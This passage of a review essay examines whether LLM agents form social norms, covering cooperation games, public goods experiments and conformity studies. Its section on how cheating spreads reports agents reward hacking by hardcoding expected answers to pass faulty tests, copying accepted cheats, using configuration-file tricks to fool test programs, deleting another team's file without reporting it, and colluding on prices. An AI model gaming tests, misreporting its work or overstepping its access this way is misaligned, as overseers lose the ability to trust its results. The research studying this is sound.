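It is also unclear how much of Claude's success came from selection. In Axelrod's program, mutation is not biased in any direction. In the donor game, a language model writes each new strategy, and Claude's new strategies were often more generous than the surviving ones they learned from, while GPT-4o's were less generous. Claude's population could therefore become more generous even if survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this problem. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also raises it, and includes a condition without selection in its experiment to avoid it.

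### Rewards instead of punishments

Public goods games allow a direct comparison between AI agents and people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted an experiment that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had run with human participants in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins a group with or without sanctions, and decides how many tokens to put into that group's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes.

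Members of the sanctioning group can then spend tokens on one another. A token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and a token spent on a reward gives the target one. In the table, free riders are agents that contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
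| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini groups eventually stopped contributing. One o1-mini agent's explanation was that a group without sanctions could not enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise the agent's own payoff.

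Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. However, the figures for o3-mini at high reasoning and for o1-preview each come from a single run.

All the models rewarded more often than they punished, while people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, so agents that reward each other equally lose nothing, whereas a punishment removes four tokens from the group.

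The Llama groups met only half of Axelrod's definition of a norm, because nearly all agents contributed but hardly any punished. In his norms game, this state of low boldness and low vengefulness lasts until a bold mutant appears. No mutant could appear in these groups, because every group consisted of copies of one model and nothing replaced the low scorers. Adding a few agents instructed to free-ride would show whether the others could defend their cooperation.

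### What newer models do

Developers have since replaced all these models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. When agents played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The newer models may have defected partly because the prompts told them to maximise their own points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had deliberately given their agents no goal.

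The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that universal defection gives 0 per cent and universal cooperation gives 100. For the last column, they simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually displaced the others.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
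| None | 7% | 2% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their past actions | 32% | Not measured |
| The same, plus records of their past partners | 23% | Not measured |
| Players can let a mediator choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

Reputation did the least to support cooperation, and extra information about earlier partners made it less effective, the reverse of what Vallinder and Hughes found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents evidently did not use this information to distinguish justified refusals to cooperate from unprovoked ones, which is how it should help in theory. They even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

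Tewolde and colleagues also classified the reasons agents gave for their choices. Most of the reasons concerned the agent's own payoffs, and hardly any concerned conforming to a social norm. If the stated reasons are accurate, these agents cooperated because the arrangement made it profitable, and were not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense.

Selection increased cooperation here because cooperators did better. Without an arrangement that rewards cooperation, selection can reduce it. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, 2026) imagine many AI assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everybody if too many of them use it heavily. They had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite write strategies for three games of this type, half under instructions to be selfish and half under instructions to serve the group.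 In a simulated population of 512, users then tended to copy the model and instructions of those who earned more.

When assistants played in groups of 64, most users switched to selfish instructions, and the population earned only 4 to 23 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the game, compared with 57 to 91 per cent in groups of four. In the public goods game, an assistant gets back half of what it contributes in a group of four but 3 per cent in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues add that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn so much that others copy them.

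These assistants couldn't punish anyone and saw only how many others had cooperated. Axelrod's norms game would produce the same result if vengefulness were fixed at zero. The result doesn't show what the same models would do if they could give up some of their own payoff to punish others.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) tested whether agents would pay to disavow a cheater after a scandal that their group had condemned. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents always paid, Sonnet 5.5 agents paid 12 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 agents never did. The test shows that willingness to pay varies greatly even among models from one developer, but with only eight simulated societies per condition, it can't establish that more capable models are less willing. A metanorm that relies on every agent being ready to punish would be hard to sustain in a population that mixed these models.

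### Are the models reciting what they have read?

Axelrod's papers and decades of public goods experiments are in the models' training data, so agents might be reproducing published results. The same objection came up for the naming game, but it is stronger here because these games are more famous. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that one reason may be how often the game appears in training data.

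Agents often behave differently from the people in the original experiments, which would be unexpected if they were reproducing known results. The models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* mostly used rewards, while people mostly used punishment. People's contributions to public goods typically decline over the rounds, but Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models stayed level or rose at every model size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

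Teo's other results suggest a subtler form of recall. The Qwen agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But when the prompt announced the final round, they didn't defect in it, even though nobody could retaliate afterwards. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the type of game rather than working out how to play the particular game. This may not hold for stronger models, since Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models that switched to defecting in the last round.

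Another test is to disguise the game as a real-world situation. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts used the language of game theory, while others described a situation such as a trade negotiation. The strategies then competed in populations of twelve agents, four of each kind, until one kind had replaced the others. If all strategies were equally good, the aggressive ones would take over a third of the time.

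| Model | Aggressive strategies win, game-theory wording | Aggressive strategies win, disguised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 12% |

Aggressive strategies did better with all four models when the game was disguised, so the familiar wording does affect the result. But they won less than a third of the time, and cooperative strategies still won most often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote their game as a story for Llama 3.3 and o1-mini. Llama kept cooperating and o1-mini kept defecting.

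*Bias Cascade* (2026) treats a model's knowledge of an effect separately from its ability to reproduce the effect in play, because an agent may have the first without the second. In one public goods game it describes, the model correctly predicted that punishment would raise contributions. They stayed higher after the initial punishment, although no agent punished again. Such a result can't rule out recitation, because the model could have acted to produce the outcome it expected. The mismatches with human behaviour are better evidence against recitation.

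### Punishment learned from profits alone

The objection does not apply to programs that were not trained on text. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. Such programs come to favour whatever has earned them the most. They learned to keep prices above the competitive level and, when one seller undercut the others, to punish it with a temporary price war.

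An example with invented numbers shows how a price war can deter undercutting. Two sellers earn 10 a week each at the high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 and its rival earns 3. In a price war, both earn 4. A seller that undercuts once and then faces a two-week price war earns 15 + 4 + 4 = 23 over three weeks, compared with 30 if it had kept to the high price. Its rival also gains by fighting back, because it earns 4 a week instead of the 3 it would earn if the undercutting continued.

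As in the trust game, second-order free-riding doesn't arise between two such sellers. The pricing programs therefore show that agents can discover punishment by trial and error, but not that they would learn to punish on behalf of a large group.

Calvano and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times with identical settings, and the programs settled on different prices from run to run, depending on their earlier interactions. The prices they learned to enforce also harmed everyone who had to pay them. Vallinder and Hughes raise the same concern about their donor game. They would not want LLM agents representing different firms to cooperate in manipulating prices, and they leave open how to build agents that cooperate only when society benefits.

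## How cheating spreads among AI agents

The pricing programs did well by their own measure at their customers' expense. AI agents can also reward hack, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a program might pass its tests only because it contains the expected answers. When agents share their work, each such cheat becomes an example that others can copy.

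Models' cheating rates differ widely even before they have an example to follow. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security startup, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. A mixed group of agents could therefore easily include one that cheats first, without anyone planting it there.

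### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which a program has to identify leap years, but a test wrongly expects 1900 to be one. A correct program fails that test, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a special case for 1900. Vaid's instructions explicitly prohibited this. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

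Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. About 16,000 of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file with the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

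This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates. The agents filled the file themselves, so a problem that invites cheating would produce more cheats to look at and more cheating anyway. Another experiment avoided this difficulty by planting a fixed number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
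| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example made a large difference to all three models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The 44 per cent in the first column is odd for a model that rarely cheats alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions saying that the program accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid showed this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty file and did not see the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A good part of the rise from 7 to 94 per cent therefore seems to come from this sentence about grading, which can affect agents before any teammate has cheated.

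### What a rejection tells an agent

In Bicchieri's terms, seeing a teammate cheat should weaken an agent's empirical expectations, while seeing the cheating rejected should help preserve its normative expectations.

Rejecting cheats reduced copying, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat. When the file also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw them cheated anyway.

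This resembles the behaviour of Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators, who followed what others had done when it conflicted with what others thought right. If agents generally learn more from what others do than from what others disapprove of, publicising a cheat after it is caught could spread it. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions as signals to bystanders about what is acceptable. But bystanders also learn from a public sanction that somebody broke the rule, and perhaps how. Punishment in Axelrod's games does not have this side effect, because every agent already knows how to defect.

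One possible remedy, which Vaid suggests testing, is to remove rejected cheats from the shared file. *PAVE* (2026), a design for simulated agents, leaves such information visible. Its agents can conclude that everyone around them is breaking a rule, but they can imitate a violation only if it passes a separate check for legitimacy.

The labels are a poor test of normative expectations, though. Correct code also fails the faulty test, so the automatic grader would label it "rejected". An agent that sees both honest and dishonest work rejected has little reason to prefer honesty. The labels also come from a grader, whereas Bicchieri's definition concerns what other members of the group think.

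A warning from a teammate is closer to what Bicchieri had in mind, and it worked much better. When agents could see an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 cheated. Only 18 did after an honest teammate posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. An endorsement from the cheat made no difference. In another experiment with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

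Agents evidently respond to disapproval, but the grader's approval can outweigh it. When the file labelled the cheat "accepted", 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. Some of the warning's effect may have come from the information in it rather than its disapproval. Copying by gpt-4.1 fell from 86 to 44 per cent when an accepted cheat had a note beside it stating only that the test was faulty.

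*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that several models complied much more after learning that a peer company had been fined. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points in Nemotron and 28 in Grok. In both cases, the agents learned about the risk of a penalty as well as what others did.

### Permission, method or norm

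Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, or they may simply learn from it a method that works. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when they explained their choice, but models' stated reasons can omit what influenced them. The experiments with different labels are better evidence for the permission explanation, while the copying of rejected cheats is evidence that agents learn the method.

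Neither explanation requires a norm. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat came from a teammate. An agent's own past attempt isn't evidence of what others do, so most of the copying from teammates would have happened without social influence.

The form of the example mattered too. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Whether the agents had a norm against cheating wouldn't explain that difference. Agents may also learn that honesty doesn't work. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14 per cent cheated, while none of the agents that started with an empty file did.

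Cheating carried over to new problems, but mainly within one conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on a first problem, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem whose file was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Many agents in the first group had presumably cheated already, so they may have been continuing their own behaviour rather than applying what they had learned about the team.

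The experiment by Ozer and colleagues separates influence from copied code more clearly. They put three agents of the same model in a team, gave each a different impossible task, and added a scripted fourth member. Depending on the condition, this member posted that it had hardcoded the expected value and that "everyone does it", posted that it had left the test failing and explained why, or posted nothing. The table shows how many agents cheated, out of 60 per model in each condition.

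| Model | Honest peer | Silent peer | Cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 78% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the seven models, a cheating peer raised cheating by only about three percentage points, and an honest one lowered it by seven. Most of the change came from DeepSeek. Its agents already cheated 78 per cent of the time beside a silent peer, so the peer's behaviour did little to reveal that cheating was possible. It apparently affected whether the agents treated cheating as acceptable.

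Agents that cheated were also more likely to call it normal practice after the cheating peer's message (14 per cent) than when their peer was silent (3 per cent). One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", although it had heard from only one teammate. These explanations are the best evidence in these experiments that agents form something like an empirical expectation, but only a minority of the agents that cheated gave them, and they may be excuses for a decision the agents had already made.

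In some cases, the peer's message had no effect because it came too late. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents never read it, and 86 per cent of them had written the expected answer into their code before the message appeared.

### Tricks that look like ordinary code

Agents may also copy a cheat without recognising it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models that learned to fool a test program, then showed these models' code to other models as reference material for different tasks. The rates below are for ten examples.

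| Model that saw the code | Trick in a configuration file | Trick that ends the tests early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

The configuration file trick probably spread more easily because the file looked like a reusable testing tool, whereas the command that ended the tests had no apparent connection with the task. A low rate of cheating doesn't always show good conduct, since some of the weaker models may have been unable to reproduce the trick.

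The ranking also differs from the one in Vaid's experiments, where OpenAI's models copied cheats and the only Claude model didn't. The model versions, tasks and kinds of cheat differed too, so it would be unwise to treat resistance to bad examples as a fixed quality of one developer's models.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, with the original cheating agent present only at the start. On hard tasks, the trick persisted in some chains after that agent had left. In a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the early-ending trick became more common as the code accumulated more persuasive justifications for it. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheating ones. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, which made cheating unusually likely to spread.

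### Two hundred and fifty-six agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. The planted agent can't have caused most of the initial cheating directly, because it had only six neighbours among 191 ordinary agents. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, perhaps because they had seen honest code fail. Cheating then probably spread between neighbours from several starting points.

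When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent after three rounds. Cheating reached 34 per cent when links were random and 26 per cent when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to establish this difference. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A visible violation can start the kind of collapse described earlier, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

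### Objecting without being able to punish

Cheating has also spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that an agent working on mathematical proofs found a way to fool the checker. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24 per cent of the agents acted as whistleblowers, auditing fake proofs, warning others and filing complaints, but had no way to stop the cheats.

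These agents had the motive to punish but lacked the power, whereas Axelrod's agents always have the power but often lack the motive. Willingness to object also varies between models. In the teams studied by Ozer and colleagues, the two Claude models told the user about the peer's cheating in 87 to 97 per cent of their reports, while the others did so in at most 20 per cent. Only two agents, both running Claude Opus, confronted the peer in the chat. Agents lost nothing by reporting, so these figures can't show which of them would still object if they stood to lose something.

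### Societies without a set game

Agents in less controlled settings can choose whom to deal with and what to do together. Passaro and colleagues mention Emergence World, a continuously running environment where groups of dozens of agents have created and maintained shared institutions. Maintaining an institution takes more than agreeing on a name, because members have to keep doing their part. But we can't tell from their cooperation alone whether they do their part because they expect it of one another, because they benefit from it, or because their models tend to cooperate anyway.

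Moltbook, a social platform for agents only, has hundreds of thousands of members organised into communities with highly hierarchical interactions, whereas everyone in Vaid's networks had six neighbours. In the naming game, stubborn agents had the most influence in well-connected positions. Cheating might likewise spread much faster from an agent with thousands of readers than from the cheat Vaid planted, although agents can resist a bad example in ways they don't resist a new name.

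In observing such societies, it is hard to tell whether agents influenced each other or were already inclined to cheat. In July 2026, a large group of agents at OpenAI worked together to tamper with a benchmark's scoring. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that agents that discover a message board for sharing exploits may already have been looking for ways to cheat. If so, their messages could have given them better methods and excuses without making them dishonest. Random assignment solves this problem in the experiments, but nobody randomly assigns agents to the communities they join on Moltbook.

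## When a regularity among AI agents counts as a norm

Copies of one language model may all cheat, cooperate or choose the same word because they share a training history, without having influenced one another. That is no more a norm than all the animals in a dry landscape drinking at the same pool because they have nowhere else to drink. Anagnou and Salge take the pool example from research on animal behaviour, along with the idea of looking for norms in what a group does before asking what its members think.

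On their definition, a norm is a regularity in a community's behaviour that the members themselves maintain and that could have turned out differently. Members can maintain a regularity only under these conditions:

- *Interaction:* agents can affect one another, in both directions.
- *Stake:* each agent acts as if it cares about something.
- *Means:* agents can affect one another's stakes through reward or punishment.

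A regularity counts as a norm only if it could have been different, which rules out races. High-frequency trading firms, for example, compete to react fastest to prices. A dedicated cable cut the round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The firms push one another to invest in speed, but every market of this kind moves toward the same outcome, the fastest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this social scaffolding.

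They contrast it with sharecropping, in which a labourer pays the landowner with part of the harvest. In a survey of over 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.

### Three tests and two cases

The definition leads to a procedure that researchers can apply to any group of agents:

1. *Regularity.* Check whether behaviour becomes more uniform across the population. If not, there is nothing to explain.
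2. *Social maintenance.* Remove the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes. If the regularity disappears, the agents were maintaining it. If it persists, it still counts if the same community maintained it earlier, as when people have internalised a norm.
3. *Multiple equilibria.* Run the system many times from similar conditions. If different runs settle on different behaviour, the regularity is a norm.

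Anagnou and Salge apply this to an experiment in *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted Solomon Asch's studies of people under group pressure. Of the factual questions, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly on its own. They then made the model the last speaker in a written dialogue in which all the earlier participants gave the same wrong answer. One model correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge when asked alone, but switched to King's College after the others chose it.

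Agreeing with the group is a regularity that nobody maintains here, because the other participants are lines of text that cannot respond to the model and so cannot reward or punish it. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated regularity. People maintained conformity among themselves, and the model reproduces it from their writing without having belonged to their community.

In small populations, the shared name in the naming game counts as a norm because agents converge on it, each agent's choice affects its partner's points, and different runs produce different names. However, no one has removed the points to see whether agreement disappears, as the maintenance test requires. Agents might keep matching names without points, since agents on the public wiki apparently copied one another without any reward.

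In large populations the convention fails the test of multiple equilibria, because every run that reaches agreement ends with the same word.

This is an odd criterion for a norm. An agent that uses the wrong word loses as many points among 10,000 agents as among ten. If every human society forbade theft, the ban would also fail the test, however severely people punished thieves. The test helps determine whether an outcome depends on a group's history or on preferences built into its members, but it doesn't measure how firmly members enforce the rule on one another.

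### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

The prompt supplies the stakes in the naming game as points, which matter only while the agent can see that text. Anagnou and Salge argue that results from such games follow largely from the payoffs, so they are weak evidence of what the agents would otherwise treat as important. An agent that buys supplies for a firm might be instructed to get a good deal but also tend to help the seller's agent. It has no score for weighing the two, so how it does so depends partly on its training.

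Stakes carried over from training can come from the human writing a model learned to predict, or from later fine-tuning, in which developers reward the responses that people prefer. Anagnou and Salge agree that fine-tuning is itself social maintenance, but point out that the rewards stop once the model is in use and never came from the agents it now interacts with.

They suggest separating the two kinds of stake by comparing prompts that state a payoff with prompts that leave the agent to decide what matters. Huynh, Pham and colleagues made nearly this comparison in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Six copies of a model each had 40 units and could put some into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, a catastrophe might destroy whatever the players had kept. In some games the risk of catastrophe was zero, so contributing helped nobody. The table shows the average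 contribution in those games.

| Model | No goal stated | Told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the models evidently tended to contribute in a way that the payoffs could not explain, and in three of them a stated goal largely overrode this tendency. Training could have given the models a concern for doing their share, or they could just be trying to meet any target the prompt mentions.

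Zhu and colleagues' experiment is less direct evidence that models have a stake in being accepted by a group. They compared four models with versions that had not been instruction-tuned, and the untuned versions conformed more, especially those of Gemma 2 and Llama 3. Anagnou and Salge infer that the tendency comes from the human text used in the first stage of training. But an untuned model is built to continue text, so after six speakers in a row have chosen B, it is likely to produce another B whether or not acceptance matters to it.

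In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested this by removing the group. They asked six small open models a question, inserted six lines stating the same wrong answer, and asked again.

| Text inserted between the two questions | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from six numbered people | 57.4% |
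| The same, from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Adding numbered people to the bare assertion did not make it more persuasive. Most apparent deference to a group in such experiments therefore doesn't require a stake in being accepted.

This objection doesn't apply to *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), because the researchers kept the group's opinions the same and changed only the circumstances. Each model took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. The researchers varied a sentence about the vote or the colleagues.

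| What the prompt added | Models that followed the others more often |
|---|---|
| The ballot is named, not secret | 4 of 6 |
| The vote will count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The others are regular colleagues, not strangers | 4 of 6 |
| The others have seen the room | 5 of 6 |

The first three rows show normative conformity, which means following others to gain approval or avoid trouble. The last row shows informational conformity, which means following others because they may know better. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a named ballot but reacted strongly to a performance review. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two kinds of conformity also changed its internal activity differently, at least in the earlier layers.

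This is the best evidence here that models acquire a social stake in training, since nothing in the prompt told them to care about their reviews. The evidence is still narrow, because the experiment used one trivial question. At least five of the six models also ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, where answers barely vary, so the 120 repetitions per condition add little evidence. A model might also treat a sentence about performance reviews as a hint about which answer the prompt's author wants.

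### Behaviour or beliefs

Bicchieri's definition requires members to prefer to follow the rule on condition that they hold certain beliefs about one another, so it classifies some cases differently from Anagnou and Salge's. A town where everyone would return lost wallets if others did, but nobody does, has a norm under Bicchieri's definition, but there is no regularity for Anagnou and Salge to test. The name agents settle on in the naming game is a norm for Anagnou and Salge, but Bicchieri would class it as a convention because it doesn't require a belief that anyone ought to use it.

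Anagnou and Salge defend their approach by pointing out that researchers who define norms in terms of human psychology would miss any norms that language models sustain in some other way. Behavioural tests can also use the logs of agents already in service. An operator could reconstruct a situation from the logs, replay it with the agents unable to affect one another's stakes, and check whether the regularity persists.

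Agents' own reports of their beliefs are a poor alternative. Hu and Qu's models seldom mentioned the inserted lines when they explained why they had changed their answer. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) warns that a model that cites "Bayesian reasoning" may only be repeating phrases from scientific texts. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at each level of risk, but contributed the same amount at every level.

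Bicchieri's account has the advantage of predicting what would change the behaviour. Suppose an operator wants to stop a group of agents from cheating. The maintenance test could show that the agents reward one another for cheating, but not whether they would stop if they learned that most others had stopped, or that most others disapproved.

Bicchieri's account also does not depend on introspection, since researchers can infer a conditional preference from how an agent's choices change when it receives different information about others. Poor knowledge of a model's inner workings is therefore a smaller obstacle to her theory than Anagnou and Salge suggest. Their tests are a good way to detect a norm, and they leave its mechanism to a later step, where Bicchieri's would be useful.

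### Evidence of a conditional preference

When six copies of a model all contribute a fair share, they could be responding to one another or following a fixed rule. To find out which, Huynh and colleagues placed one agent at a time with five scripted partners. For four of the five models, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in the agent's contributions, so these agents were not simply following a fixed rule.

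An agent can respond to others without following a norm, however. GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 8 units when its partners gave nothing and 4 or 5 when they gave the maximum, which looks more like free-riding. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 8 when its partners gave nothing and about 15 when they gave the maximum, as a conditional follower might. But the target could not be reached when the partners gave nothing, so giving less was also the profitable choice.

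A better experiment would keep the agent's payoffs the same whatever the others did, as in the charity experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues. It would also vary separately what others do and what they think one ought to do. The agent's choice should be secret, to exclude fear of punishment. The predictions would be:

| What the agent learns about others | Habit | Descriptive norm | Social norm |
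|---|---|---|---|
| Most comply and think one ought to | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Most comply but see no obligation | Complies | Complies | Stops |
| Most think one ought to but don't comply | Complies | Stops | Stops |
| Most do neither | Complies | Stops | Stops |

Bito and colleagues' experiment doesn't supply this evidence, because the colleagues said which fruit they preferred, not that anyone ought to vote for it.

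The experimenter should state the information directly, because agents that have to work it out by watching may never form the expectation. Teo, for example, told agents the average contribution of the others and recorded how they responded. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting where the other agents followed an arbitrary hidden rule, such as using a particular door. Any agent that broke the rule received a visible red X.

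The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55 per cent of the later trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44 per cent, but in 91 per cent when it was told the rule. The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed in a nonexistent rule about keeping its distance while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty, and gave up the belief only after it was itself penalised.

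Two controls would help rule out simpler explanations. One would present the same information without attributing it to any group, as Hu and Qu did. The other would attribute it to a group with no connection to the agent. If the agent is following a norm of its own group, this attribution should affect its behavior much less.

Conditional followers should also respond to how many others comply, but the evidence that AI models do so is mixed. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 33 per cent of the time to a majority of three and 70 per cent to a majority of six. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models often conformed less to ten participants than to five.

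### Where the human models may not fit

The models of human norms assume that agents decide separately. In Granovetter's model of a crowd, people's thresholds differ, so one person's decision can prompt the next. Copies of an AI model, however, may all change at once. Groups of Qwen3-235B agents in Huynh and colleagues' game contributed steadily for nine rounds, then nearly all stopped in the tenth. They reached the target in 2 per cent of games, although every group would have succeeded if each agent had repeated its previous move.

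In Axelrod's games, agents also keep the points they win, whereas an LLM agent usually acts for somebody else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two games about dividing money to show that people apply different norms to a model acting on their behalf. They thought the model should be neither ungenerous nor too generous when it made the first offer or decided alone, but they did not object if it enforced fairness in response to another player. An agent may therefore face one set of expectations from its owner and another from the agents around it. The owner would pay any fine, so a fine would change the agent's behaviour only if the agent took the owner's loss into account or the owner changed the agent's instructions as a result.

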